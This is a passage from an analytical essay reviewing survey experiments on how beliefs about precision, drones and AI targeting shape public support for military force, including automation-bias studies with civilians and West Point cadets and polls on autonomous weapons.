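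Cues can also make strikes seem less precise. *This changes things*, a study of how people come to see strikes as precise, points to the prominence of children in news reports, popular culture and social media about war. Neither a photograph of a dead child nor a video of a missile hitting its target shows how often strikes go wrong.

### What people believe about strikes

There is little direct evidence of what people believe about the accuracy of strikes. In his doctoral dissertation, *Morality as Causality*, Davis (2019) found only a handful of studies of public opinion on drones, all about why people supported the strikes. Davis, who had operated the cameras and lasers on US drones, became interested in opponents of the strikes after protesters gathered outside his base in 2013 with signs that read "Drones Kill Children!" He had assumed that most Americans knew better.

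Davis ran a survey experiment with politics students at Arizona State University. Opposition to drone strikes was largely associated with the beliefs that the strikes were unnecessary for protecting the United States and that they killed more civilians than strikes by conventional aircraft. This gives some support to the link between belief in precision and consent. But students at one university do not represent the American public. The question about civilians also asked only for a comparison with conventional aircraft, so a respondent could think drones killed fewer civilians and still think they killed a great many.

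Davis also found that moral attitudes predicted both the beliefs and the support. He argues that a message from officials or the media changes a person's opinion only after the person comes to believe it, which depends largely on their moral outlook. If so, two people could hear the same speech by Brennan and form opposite beliefs. Part of the connection between belief and support would then come from values that shape both, so correcting the belief would change fewer minds than one would expect from the raw figures.

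Researchers could measure perceived precision better by asking people how many strikes in a hundred they think hit the wrong person, and how many bystanders they think die in each strike. Neither Davis's questions nor the Pew question about concern for civilians covers these estimates.

### Trusting a machine's advice

Researchers have more carefully measured a related belief, that a machine's identification is probably right. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran an experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only urban adults. Jungherr and colleagues' attitude survey, which also covered 9,000 people in nine countries, is a separate study.

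Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or to an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback and got an average of 2.65 right, hardly better than guessing. Ten real rounds followed, with a limit of ten or seven seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. After answering, respondents usually received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still going through it. The researchers randomised all of this, including whether the advice was correct. Half of the advice conditions gave wrong advice, so the adviser was presumably right about half the time, however it was described.

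Respondents changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. They switched most often on a human analyst's advice when the adviser was fully trained, but more often on the AI's when the adviser was still in training. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even a partly trained algorithm to a partly trained person.

The description of the testing was the closest thing in the experiment to an official claim of accuracy. Telling people that the AI had been tested extensively raised switching by only about 1.7 percentage points, almost the same as for a human analyst. The effect was larger among people whose trust in AI was already above the median. Among the rest, the description mattered less than their existing view of the technology.

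Horowitz and Kahn combined respondents' knowledge of, familiarity with and experience of AI into one index. The estimated chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20 per cent for people at the bottom of the index, 25 per cent in the middle and 16 per cent at the top. The average respondent was near the peak. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident. But a background in AI can't be randomly assigned, so some other difference between the groups might explain the curve. Changing an answer was also not necessarily a mistake, since some of the advice was right.

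### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had been to university and were no older than 25. They looked for mistakes in the easier rounds, where a careful respondent could check the AI's advice against the picture.

| Outcome in the easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
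|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice (automation bias) | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not follow correct advice (algorithm aversion) | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to make an error by following the AI. These percentages appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the modelled chance of following it was 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets. The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's training. They switched 8.5 per cent of the time when it was complete and 4.6 per cent when it was not, while the young civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases.

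The second row of the table probably overstates how much people distrust machines. If 702 people each did five easier rounds and got AI advice in 45 per cent of them, they would have had advice in about 1,580 rounds, which is close to the 1,592 the researchers analysed. The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the respondent. If so, someone who was right the first time and kept their answer would count as averse to the algorithm. The researchers also warn that the measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

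The whole comparison has other limits. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. The civilians answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets answered three years later. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right compared with the civilians' 52 per cent, although the difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The paper gives overall switching rates of 23 per cent for civilians and 14 per cent for cadets in its tables, but 11.6 and 6.5 per cent in its text, and does not reconcile them. The researchers suggest that training may explain why the cadets switched less in both sets of figures, but the study's design can't prove it.

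### From advice to approval

These experiments do not show that people who accept a machine's advice will also accept a war. Someone could trust the software completely to find a militant and still think it wrong to kill him. The respondents had a picture, their own answer and a question with a correct solution, whereas a voter has no picture and must also judge whether the war is lawful, necessary and worth the harm and expense.

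Mentioning AI may not make a strike sound more precise. In the nine-country survey, 46 per cent agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, but 43 per cent called it dangerous and 36 per cent sinister. If people carry those views over to strikes, announcing the use of AI would reassure some voters and alarm others. The small effect of the testing claim also suggests that official assurances mostly work on people who already trust the technology, much as Davis found that beliefs about drones followed moral attitudes. However, months of briefings and strike videos could have a considerably larger effect than a single sentence in a survey.

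The experiments are better evidence about the people who check a system's suggestions than about the public that hears of them. Horowitz and Kahn had argued that ordinary adults could stand in for military personnel on a task like this one, and the cadets' results cast doubt on that. The results also suggest that human reviewers can catch many of a machine's errors when they can see the evidence. The reviewers in Gaza who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name had longer than the cadets did, but they were judging whether a man was a militant, which can't be checked against a chart of wing shapes.

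## Whether drones make people readier to approve force

Drones provide the best evidence on whether a weapon can make people more willing to accept force. They keep their crews out of danger and let them watch a target for hours before firing. Critics of the US drone campaigns have long argued that this combination makes strikes too easy to approve.

### The moral hazard argument

The term moral hazard comes from insurance, where a driver whose policy covers theft may be less careful about locking the car. The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps applied the idea to drones in *The Moral Hazard of Drones*, a *New York Times* essay of July 2012, and in other work that Walsh and Schulzke summarise. Their argument has three premises.

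The argument that drones make people readier to approve force starts from the claim that precise, remote weapons make an attack less risky for the state that carries it out. A government that wanted to kill someone abroad used to risk its own soldiers or agents, public anger if they died or were captured, and retaliation. Drones remove most of these risks. When Serb forces shot down the American pilot Scott O'Grady over Bosnia in 1995, he evaded capture for six days and his rescue became a major news story. The loss of a Predator drone there that August attracted much less attention.

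The next premise is that risking fewer soldiers' lives raises public support, or at least removes a reason to object. Kaag and Kreps see the public's unwillingness to lose soldiers as one of the main ways citizens hold a government to account. The last premise is that leaders who no longer fear this reaction will strike more often, because in practice they don't have to "obtain popular permission to go to war". The people who live near the targets suffer the harm instead of soldiers.

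Under the second premise, voters might either become keener on strikes or stop paying attention to them. A survey can detect the first reaction by asking people whether they approve. It is badly suited to detecting the second, because respondents who have just read a news story about a planned strike are already giving it more thought than most voters would. Even a solid finding that drones do not raise approval would therefore not rule out that they make voters less attentive.

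Most of the argument concerns soldiers' safety, but in one passage of their essay, quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *as drones grown more precise their targets become increasingly vague*, Kaag and Kreps suggest that accurate weapons may allow officials to become "lax in their moral decision-making" about whom to target. They contrast the exactness of the weapon with the vagueness of terms such as "terrorist" and "contingent threat". Suchman similarly complains that officials confuse hitting a target with identifying it, but in Kaag and Kreps's account the officials themselves may be misled.

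Other critics start from the just-war tradition, which permits war only as a last resort. In a *New York Times* interview excerpted in UC Irvine's *The moral case for drones* (2012), the political scientist Daniel Brunstetter said he feared drones were becoming "a default strategy to be used almost anywhere". The peace scholar David Cortright, writing in Cato Unbound's *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (2012), worries that having such weapons may weaken the moral and political constraints on going to war. He denies that he objects to keeping soldiers safe.

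### The case for the cleaner weapon

The philosopher Bradley Strawser argues that armed forces have a moral duty to protect their own personnel as far as they can, so it would be wrong to send a person into danger that a machine could face instead. The same reasoning extends to civilians. If a state is going to attack a target anyway, it should use the weapon that would kill fewer bystanders. A state that chose a cruder weapon to keep its voters uneasy about war would be killing additional people for that purpose.

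Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu accept that drones lower the threshold for force and think this could be a good thing. A state has little to gain from stopping a massacre in someone else's country and may do so only if it expects to lose nobody. They write that for humanitarian intervention, "the bug is in fact a feature". They judge the lower threshold by which wars it allows.

Strawser's duty concerns how to fight, whereas his opponents mostly worry about when to fight, so both sides could be right. But a better way to fight may change a government's decision about when to fight. Walzer, who wrote *Just and Unjust Wars*, seems torn between the two concerns. He thinks the old argument about targeted killing still makes sense when the weapon is a drone, but it leaves him uneasy.

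Total civilian deaths rise whenever the number of strikes grows by a larger factor than the deaths per strike shrink. Suppose a government with an older weapon would launch 100 strikes, each killing two civilians on average, for a total of 200 deaths. With a new weapon that kills one civilian per strike, 100 strikes would kill 100 civilians, but 250 strikes would kill 250. The new weapon would save 100 lives in the strikes that would have happened anyway, but the 150 extra strikes would kill 150 people. The break-even point is 200 strikes.

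The calculation leaves out whatever the extra strikes achieve, and some might prevent attacks that would have killed more people. It also assumes that the number of strikes will increase. US drone strikes in Pakistan did increase, from two in 2006 and four in 2007 to 34 in 2008, 53 in 2009 and 119 in 2010. But the United States had been firing missiles from drones since 2001, and in early 2008 it changed its rules to allow signature strikes on unnamed groups of armed men. The number of strikes fell to 73 in 2011, before officials tightened the rules in early 2012, and to 48 in 2012. Drones made 119 strikes in a year possible, but their availability can't explain why there were only four in 2007.

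### How much the weapon matters

Walsh and Schulzke tested the second premise, that lower costs raise support. For their first study, a conjoint experiment, the polling firm YouGov recruited 1,000 people representative of American adults. Each respondent imagined being the secretary of defence and chose one attack from each of five proposed pairs. The attacks varied at random in weapon, target, purpose, chance of success, chance of civilian deaths and the opinion of foreign bodies such as NATO.

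| Change in the proposed attack | Effect on the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Piloted aircraft instead of a drone | −1.4 (not statistically significant) |
| Ground troops instead of a drone | −7.3 |
| An enemy commander as the target instead of low-level fighters | +7.8 |
| Protecting oil shipments instead of denying al Qaeda a safe haven | −10.9 |
| High instead of low chance of civilian deaths | −15.9 |
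| High instead of low chance of success | +18.3 |

Respondents preferred drones to ground troops, as did Democrats and Republicans separately, but they barely distinguished drones from piloted aircraft. In the book's estimates, a high risk to civilians had more than twice the effect of switching from drones to troops, and a high chance of success had two and a half times the effect. At one point, however, the book describes the advantage of drones over troops as about as large as the effect of likely success or of a low risk to civilians.

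Respondents had to pick one attack from each pair, so their choices show which attack they preferred, not whether they would have accepted either. They also rated each attack from 1 to 7 on whether the United States should carry it out, which comes closer to measuring the threshold for force. The weapon was among the weaker influences on these ratings too.

The second experiment used three versions of a news story about a planned attack on al Qaeda camps in Yemen, which differed in whether drones, piloted aircraft or paratroopers would carry it out. Walsh and Schulzke ran it with 1,000 people representative of American adults and again with 1,202 recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Mechanical Turk users tend to be younger and more liberal than the general public.

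Many people supported the attack in every version. In the representative sample, the odds of giving a higher level of support were 28 per cent lower among those who read about paratroopers than among those who read about drones, after adjusting for age, party and other characteristics. For example, if 40 per cent of those who read about drones gave the attack the highest rating, about 32 per cent of those who read about paratroopers would do so. The difference between drones and paratroopers was somewhat larger in the Mechanical Turk sample. The difference between drones and piloted aircraft was not statistically significant in either sample.

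### Safety for soldiers or precision

The researchers then asked respondents what they expected to happen. Those who read about paratroopers thought American deaths were much more likely than those who read about drones did. But the three groups gave similar estimates of how likely the attack was to succeed and to kill civilians. On average, then, respondents did not believe that a drone would be more precise than a team of paratroopers.

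Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones gain their extra support mainly by keeping soldiers safe. They find little sign that it comes from what they call selectivity, the ability to hit a chosen target while sparing the people nearby. This is convincing for the weapon as they described it. However, in the story respondents read, drones would put no American at risk, and there was no equivalent promise about civilians. The conjoint experiment partly addresses this problem, because respondents received no information about risks to soldiers and still expected far fewer American deaths from drones. But Walsh and Schulzke did not tell respondents in either experiment that drones were precise. Together, the experiments show that most respondents took the word "drone" to imply safety for the crew but not much about safety for civilians. They do not show how respondents would have reacted to a believable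 promise that civilians would be safe.

Support for attacks can also depend on their purpose. In a third experiment, with more than 3,300 Mechanical Turk respondents, Walsh and Schulzke wrote stories about four kinds of US mission in Yemen: attacking al Qaeda before it could strike America, stopping Yemen from attacking oil tankers, helping Yemen's government to defeat rebels, and stopping Yemen's army from massacring minorities. Each mission had three versions, one with drones, one with piloted aircraft and one with ground troops, making twelve stories in all.

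Respondents supported using drones more than ground troops for every mission. For the tankers, the rebels and the massacres, they were 15 to 20 percentage points less likely to approve if the mission used troops instead of drones. For al Qaeda, the difference was about half as large. The mission mattered even more than the weapon, since sending troops against al Qaeda was more popular than using drones for any of the other three purposes.

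Walsh and Schulzke call the effect of drones modest and stress that between 20 and 40 per cent of respondents opposed the attacks even when no American would be in danger. But the pattern of responses fits the moral hazard argument better than their summary suggests. Most people thought al Qaeda worth fighting even if soldiers might die, so removing that risk changed relatively few minds. It changed more minds when people thought less was at stake. Drones therefore increased support most for optional wars, which are the ones that worry critics such as Brunstetter. The results also give some support to Beauchamp and Savulescu, since drones made intervention against a massacre more acceptable, though it remained the least popular of the four missions.

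Events can easily matter more to public support for force than the choice of weapon. In the June 2014 poll about the Islamic State, 56 per cent of Americans favoured drone strikes and 43 per cent favoured strikes by manned aircraft. By mid-September, after the group had publicly executed an American journalist, 71 per cent favoured air strikes in Iraq. The questions differed, and the later one did not specify manned aircraft, but the 28-point rise is about twice the 13-point gap between drones and manned aircraft. Walsh and Schulzke reasonably conclude that drones could create a majority for force only when the public is closely divided.

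### When there are other options

None of these experiments told respondents whether force was necessary. The political scientist Aaron Hoffman and his colleagues have shown that this omission inflates support for war, because people assume that a government planning an attack has run out of other options. When the researchers mentioned a workable alternative, support fell.

Walsh and Schulzke used this finding to test moral hazard directly. If people object to unnecessary force mainly because soldiers might die, they should care much less about alternatives when the plan involves drones than when it involves troops. The new story described an American attack to help Iraqi soldiers defend an important bridge against militants. As before, the attack used drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops. Half of the respondents read that the secretary of defence had found the decision easy because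 the alternatives were unlikely to work. The other half read that he had found it difficult because the alternatives were likely to work. The analysis covers 1,147 Mechanical Turk respondents.

Reading about good alternatives made respondents between 10 and 20 per cent less likely to support the attack, whichever of the three weapons it used. The reduction was similar for drones and troops. Walsh and Schulzke found no sign that drones made people favour unnecessary strikes, and they conclude that critics have overstated the moral hazard, at least among the public.

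This is good evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that people stop caring about alternatives once their own soldiers are safe, but weaker evidence against more moderate versions. The estimated effects of a good alternative were −0.67 for drones and −0.79 for troops, on the statistical model's scale. The difference is about 0.13, but the standard errors imply a margin of error of about 0.55 either way. The sample was too small to establish whether drones had no effect on how much people cared about alternatives or a large one.

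The test also compares changes in support, but a weaker threshold for approving force could show up in the level of support instead. Suppose a good alternative cuts support for sending troops from 50 to 35 per cent, and support for using drones from 60 to 45 per cent. The test would find no moral hazard, because support falls by 15 points in both cases. Yet ten more people in every hundred would approve of unnecessary force if it used drones rather than troops. The book describes support as roughly equal across the three weapons in this experiment, which would count against this possibility, but its published analysis treats each weapon separately and doesn't test for differences between them.

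The book calls the alternatives peaceful, but the story mentioned dropping weapons to the Iraqi troops or flying in Iraqi reinforcements. Both would have continued the battle with Iraqis doing the fighting. A respondent who preferred them might have wanted to avoid an American attack, or might only have thought that Iraqis should defend their own bridge. Neither preference shows what that person would say if the alternative were negotiation, arrest or leaving the target alone.

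Moral hazard could also lead people to back strikes that will probably fail, since the attacker loses little when a drone strike fails. The evidence on this conflicts. In an earlier experiment with 1,248 Americans recruited online, Walsh found that describing a drone strike as unlikely to succeed reduced support less than the prospect of either American or civilian deaths did. He concluded that some people would accept deadly force even when it was likely to fail. But in the conjoint experiment, success was the most important feature. This later study deserves more weight because it had a representative sample and stated the chance of success for every weapon. However, its respondents were choosing between two strikes, so they had good reason to pick the one more likely to work.

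### When the weather chooses the weapon

All of these results depend on information equivalence, which means that respondents imagine the same war in each version of the story, apart from the weapon. Respondents may instead imagine different wars, because governments do not choose weapons at random. In 2011, for example, Obama sent special forces rather than a drone to kill Osama bin Laden. Someone who reads that paratroopers will attack a camp may infer that the target is unusually important, which would raise support, or that a long war is about to begin, which would lower it. Someone who reads about drones may infer that the area is too dangerous for soldiers. The measured effect of the weapon then includes the effects of these guesses.

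McDonald and Walsh dealt with this problem by adapting Walsh's earlier design in three new survey experiments, which led respondents to believe that the weather had determined whether the attack would use drones or ground troops. Respondents could not infer from the weather how important the target was or how long the war would last, so they had less reason to imagine different wars for drones and ground troops. Support for military action no longer differed between the two.

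One online catalogue of replications lists this as a failed replication of Walsh and Schulzke, which is a little unfair because the new experiments changed the design on purpose. The original result could still accurately describe how people react to news about drones. In that case, drones would raise support in practice, although partly because of what people assume about the wars in which governments use them.

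The null result is also puzzling. Giving the weather as the reason for choosing a weapon should keep respondents from guessing about the enemy, but it shouldn't remove the most obvious difference between drones and paratroopers, that only the paratroopers risk being killed. If safety for soldiers raises support, as the earlier experiments suggested, drones should have kept some advantage. Perhaps people care less about the risk to soldiers than critics assume, at least for a single limited attack. Or the weather explanation may have made the government sound careful, so respondents worried less about the soldiers it would send.

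*Prone to Drone*, a Purdue University dissertation, reports a contrasting result from experiments that varied the amount and type of risk in a series of scenarios. Respondents saw drones as less risky than ground forces, which made them more supportive of military force. The two findings are compatible if people respond to risk when a story draws attention to it and otherwise give it little thought. Together they suggest that drones increase support in some settings, but that the effect depends heavily on what else people are told and is therefore a poor basis for predicting a large shift in opinion.

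### Varying the deaths and keeping the drone

A British poll roughly reversed the design of the American experiments by keeping the weapon the same and changing the number of civilians who might die. *British public divided on merits of drone strikes, says new study* (2013) reports the results of the poll, which the University of Surrey and RUSI ran with YouGov. Respondents read that the British government might be passing information to the United States to help it carry out drone strikes on known terrorists, then said whether they would support such help.

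| Civilian deaths in the scenario | Support for an ordinary strike | Support for a strike to stop an imminent attack on Britain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 74% |
| 2–3 | 43% | 64% |
| 10–15 | 32% | 60% |

No British soldier was at risk in any of these scenarios, so concern for the troops could not explain differences in support. Support for an ordinary strike was 24 points lower with two or three civilian deaths than with none, and another 11 points lower with 10–15. The first few deaths seem to have mattered most, perhaps because they turned a strike that harmed no civilians into one that killed innocent people.

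When the question gave no figure for civilian deaths, 55 per cent supported helping with a strike, exactly halfway between the results when it specified no deaths and when it specified two or three. This suggests that the public as a whole did not assume that drone strikes killed no civilians, and that a credible guarantee of no civilian deaths could have raised support by about 12 points. Some of that gain might have come from the wording, because a guarantee in a survey question is much more reliable than any a government can offer.

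An imminent attack on Britain made people far less sensitive to civilian deaths, and 60 per cent supported the strike even if it would kill 10–15 civilians. This resembles the American result for al Qaeda, where the weapon mattered less because the cause seemed more urgent. In both countries, the expected harm from a strike affected support more when people saw less need for the strike. Belief in precision would therefore probably increase support most for less urgent strikes.

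The poll was not a randomised experiment like the American ones. If the same people answered the questions in sequence, they would have noticed the death toll rising and might have felt that their support should fall. The size of the drop is therefore less certain than its direction, which matches the result of the conjoint experiment.

Fifty-seven per cent of the British respondents agreed that drones keep casualties down because no ground troops have to go in, and 47 per cent agreed that they do so because they are more accurate than other weapons. Accuracy was the less popular reason, as Walsh and Schulzke would have predicted. Joel Faulkner Rogers, who analysed the poll for YouGov, also reported notable concern that drones could make foreign intervention too easy. So the public seems to share some of the critics' worry about moral hazard, even though a majority supports strikes on known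 terrorists in principle.

### What the drone results say about accuracy

McDonald and Walsh's findings do not rule out that a belief in accuracy affects support. Their experiments changed the weapon, and a weapon can affect support through accuracy only if people think it is more accurate than the alternative. In the earlier Yemen experiment, respondents expected drones, piloted aircraft and paratroopers to pose about the same risk to civilians. If the word "drone" did not change what people believed about civilian deaths, comparing drones with troops could not show how that belief affects support.

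Studies that state the risk to civilians directly find much larger effects. The conjoint experiment found a difference of 15.9 points between a high and a low risk of civilian deaths, and the British poll found a difference of 24 points between no deaths and two or three. These figures suggest that people care about precision, in the sense of sparing civilians, and that many would accept a strike only if they believed it would spare them.

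The effect of an official claim is likely to be much smaller, because it depends on how many people the claim persuades. Suppose a government's claim that its new software makes civilian deaths unlikely persuades one listener in five to lower their estimate of the risk from high to low. If those listeners react like the respondents in the conjoint experiment, average support rises by a fifth of 15.9, or about three points. If half of the listeners change their minds, it rises by about eight points. These are rough estimates, because the respondents chose between attacks rather than deciding whether to attack at all.

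Most of the extra support for drones seems to come from the fact that they put no pilot at risk. Software that selects targets does not offer that protection, so it could raise support only if people believed that the strikes would succeed or that fewer civilians would die. Officials who promote AI targeting make such claims, but the Yemen stories that Walsh and Schulzke used to compare drones with ground troops did not include any. Those comparisons therefore give little reason to expect that mentioning AI will raise support by itself, but they do not rule out that a convincing claim about its accuracy would.

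## How stated accuracy changes support for AI and autonomous weapons

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion*, tested how a stated risk of error changes people's choice of weapon. In June 2022 they asked 999 American adults to choose between two drones for the same attack, and told most of them how the drones compared in their risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents. Neither drone carried a pilot, so crew safety could not affect the choice.

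### One attack, two drones

Respondents read that their country had joined a UN-mandated force fighting the Islamist group Boko Haram in Nigeria. Intelligence pointed to a suspected training camp in a village. To attack it, the commander had to choose between a remote-controlled drone, flown by a human pilot who would decide what to hit, and an autonomous drone, flown by a computer program that would choose the target "without further human input". Respondents also read that the strike might hit civilians the attackers had mistaken for targets.

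Each respondent saw one of five versions. The control version added no information. In the equal-risk version, data from previous operations showed that the two drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents. Another version gave the same risks and added that officers would be held accountable for any unlawful killing. In the remaining two, the remote-controlled drone's risk was higher, modestly in one and by a large margin in the other. The researchers kept the stated risks fairly low so that the attack would seem plausible.

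Respondents then said which drone the commander should use. Those who answered "neither" then had to pick one, and the main results use that forced choice. The article gives the control group's share as 7 per cent and reports the other differences as odds ratios. Together with the group sizes, these imply the following numbers.

| Version of the story | Chose the autonomous drone | Share |
|---|---|---|
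| No information about risk | 16 of 216 | 7% |
| Equal risk | 28 of 202 | 14% |
| Equal risk, officers accountable | 31 of 189 | 16% |
| Remote-controlled drone modestly riskier | 117 of 188 | 62% |
| Remote-controlled drone much riskier | 137 of 204 | 67% |

Support for the autonomous drone was 48 percentage points higher when the remote-controlled drone was modestly riskier than when the risks were equal. Few survey experiments on the use of force find an effect close to that size. The other differences are much less certain. Chance could easily explain the differences between 14 and 16 per cent and between 62 and 67 per cent. The rise from 7 to 14 per cent is only just statistically significant, and it loses significance when the sample is weighted to match the US population.

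It made little difference whether the remote-controlled drone was slightly or much riskier, but this may be a result of the forced choice. Someone who cares only about sparing civilians should pick the safer drone whether it is safer by one point or by thirty. More surprisingly, a third of respondents still chose the remote-controlled drone after reading that it was much more likely to hit the wrong people. Some of them may not have believed the figures. The rest showed algorithm aversion in the strict sense, since they rejected the autonomous drone even though it was more reliable.

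Earlier work combined accuracy with other advantages. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys, describes a 2015 US experiment in which 61 per cent supported autonomous weapons that would protect American soldiers and work better than the alternatives. Support was 41 per cent when the weapons were for offensive use and worked no better than the alternatives. The 20-point difference could come from concern for soldiers, the weapons' effectiveness or the contrast between defence and attack.

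The 48-point shift is also far larger than the effect of a general assurance in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft-identification task, where telling people that an AI had undergone extensive testing made them only 1.7 points more likely to change their answer on its advice. The two outcomes are too different to compare closely, but a specific error rate, given alongside that of the alternative, is probably much more persuasive than a statement that the system works well, which is the kind of claim governments mostly make.

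### What people expect without a figure

Rosendorf and colleagues showed the control version to another 300 Americans and asked them to estimate each drone's risk of misidentifying its target. The average estimates were about 37 per cent for the remote-controlled drone and 55 per cent for the autonomous one. This is one of the few direct measures of perceived precision, and it suggests that Americans don't think of drones as precise at all. They expected a human pilot to choose the wrong target more than a third of the time. (People with no idea of the answer often guess near 50 per cent, so the gap between the two estimates is more informative than their level.)

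People who thought the autonomous drone relatively less risky were more likely to choose it, and the odds rose by about 3.6 per cent for each percentage point of difference in the estimates. Closing the 18-point gap would therefore multiply the odds by about 1.9. In the main experiment, telling people that the risks were equal multiplied them by 2.0. This agreement is reassuring because the two results come from different people and different methods.

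The expectation of more errors explains only part of the aversion to autonomous weapons. Among respondents who read that the risks were equal, 86 per cent still wanted a human pilot, whereas they should have split about evenly if errors were their only concern. For many, however, that preference must have been weak, because a modest difference in risk was enough to reverse the majority. When the risks were equal, even a slight preference for a human would have settled the choice.

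### Outside the United States

Americans may be unusual, and people may approve of attacking Boko Haram more readily than other enemies. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues tested both possibilities with an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis, recording them before collecting the data. They varied the information about the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

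The Peace Research Center Prague announced in February 2026 that people in all four countries responded similarly to the risk information, and that the type of enemy had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall than those in the other three countries. The announcement gives the direction of these results but not their size, so it does not show that support would shift by as much as 48 points elsewhere. The finding about the enemy does make it less likely that people in earlier experiments accepted autonomous weapons only because the targets were terrorists.

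The initial aversion to autonomous weapons may vary more between countries than the response to risk does. A 2024 survey in Japan by Arai and Matsumoto, covered in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, found that respondents put more weight on avoiding civilian casualties than military ones, but showed no significant preference for remote-controlled weapons over fully autonomous ones. In the American control group, 93 per cent preferred the remote-controlled drone.

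### Six military uses of AI

Autonomous drones are an extreme case of military AI. Jungherr and colleagues covered a wider range of uses in their nine-country survey, which asked respondents to rate six uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The nine-country figures below are simple averages of the countries' scores.

| Use of AI | Nine countries | US | UK | China |
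|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes | 5.27 | 5.22 | 5.08 | 5.50 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 5.15 | 5.15 | 4.94 | 5.47 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 5.10 | 4.99 | 4.71 | 5.52 |
| Identifying potential targets for future air strikes | 5.05 | 4.85 | 4.67 | 5.41 |
| Suggesting options for attack during combat | 4.92 | 4.83 | 4.45 | 5.40 |
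| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.51 | 4.31 | 3.89 | 4.98 |

Of the 54 country scores, only the British score for fully autonomous force falls below the scale's midpoint of 4. In the United States, target identification scored 0.37 points lower than the analysis of satellite images and 0.54 points higher than autonomous force. People therefore seem considerably more comfortable with software that suggests targets than with a machine that attacks them. Experiments on autonomous weapons probably make the public seem more uneasy about systems such as Maven than it is, as long as people believe someone is checking the suggestions.

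The wording may have made both uses sound more acceptable. The statement about target identification left out whether the targets were people, how often the software was wrong and how long anyone would spend checking. The statement about autonomous force described a "defense system" destroying "enemy units on the battlefield", and few readers would picture civilians there.

Many respondents also had no opinion. In the United States, 211 of the 1,000 respondents gave no rating for target identification. In France, 28.5 per cent answered "cannot assess" to all six questions, compared with 6.6 per cent in China. People who rated none of the uses tended to be more opposed in principle to lethal autonomy and less convinced of AI's benefits. The averages therefore probably overstate acceptance a little, and some of the apparent permissive consensus may be a lack of settled views.

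Events may have changed these opinions since. Fieldwork ran from 28 January to 2 March 2026, so most respondents probably answered before the strike on the school in Minab on 28 February, and almost none could have known that AI might have played a part in it.

### Optimism about AI and belief in precision

Belief that AI benefits society was the best predictor of support for military AI in the nine-country survey. Respondents who scored two points higher on the seven-point benefits scale rated military AI about 0.9 points higher, after adjusting for age, sex, education, attitudes to military force and other views. A two-point difference in hawkishness was associated with a difference of only about 0.3 points in that rating.

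Jungherr and colleagues suggest that people judge military AI by the AI they already know. Many voters have used a chatbot but few have seen a targeting system, so someone who finds AI useful at work may assume that it will be useful to an army. This is a reasonable way to form an opinion without much information, but an AI's ability to draft emails is little evidence that AI can recognise militants.

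The four statements on the benefits scale were that AI would expand the economy, help governments plan and manage crises, help political parties communicate with voters, and help humanity deal with existential threats. Somebody could agree with all four and still expect targeting software to make terrible mistakes. Because the scale did not measure perceived precision, the result does not show that people support military AI because they think it is precise.

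Even if the survey had asked about precision, the answers would not have shown whether believing in it increases support, because people who like new technology in general could be more likely both to see benefits in AI and to approve of its military uses. Some respondents may also tend to choose high numbers whatever the question, which would help to explain why those who saw more risks in AI were also more supportive. This tendency can't be the whole explanation, because respondents who agreed more strongly that lethal autonomy was wrong did not give higher ratings overall.

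### Objections that accuracy can answer

Better performance will satisfy some critics of autonomous weapons but not others. In *Morally opposed*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) classify attitudes to these weapons by whether the attitude is a moral conviction and whether it concerns the weapons' results or their inherent nature. They tested this scheme in two waves of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans.

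The combinations give four types of reasoning, which Horowitz and Maxey's 2020 draft labelled operational outcome, moral outcome, moral instinct and technology sceptics. One person might oppose an autonomous weapon because she expects it to kill more civilians, which she considers a grave wrong. Another might oppose it because he thinks no machine should decide to kill a human being. Both objections are moral, but proof that the weapon kills fewer civilians than a human operator does would remove only hers. A third person may have no moral objection but doubt that the weapon works, and a successful test could satisfy them.

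Horowitz and Maxey found that moral conviction was common, that opponents had varied reasons, and that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. So even if most opponents in a poll call autonomous weapons immoral, their opposition may not be fixed.

Comments from the drone experiment illustrate the difference. One respondent wrote, "I don't believe AI is advanced enough to properly distinguish between targets yet". The word "yet" suggests that this person could change their mind. Another wrote that if a drone was killing people, "it needs to be done by human hands". Most people in the control group who chose the remote-controlled drone gave reasons like the first respondent's.

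A month after the experiment, Rosendorf and colleagues asked 836 of the same respondents about human dignity, including whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. People with stronger concerns about dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but this relationship was not significant among those who had read that the remote-controlled drone was riskier. Many seem to have set the principle aside when following it would have endangered more civilians.

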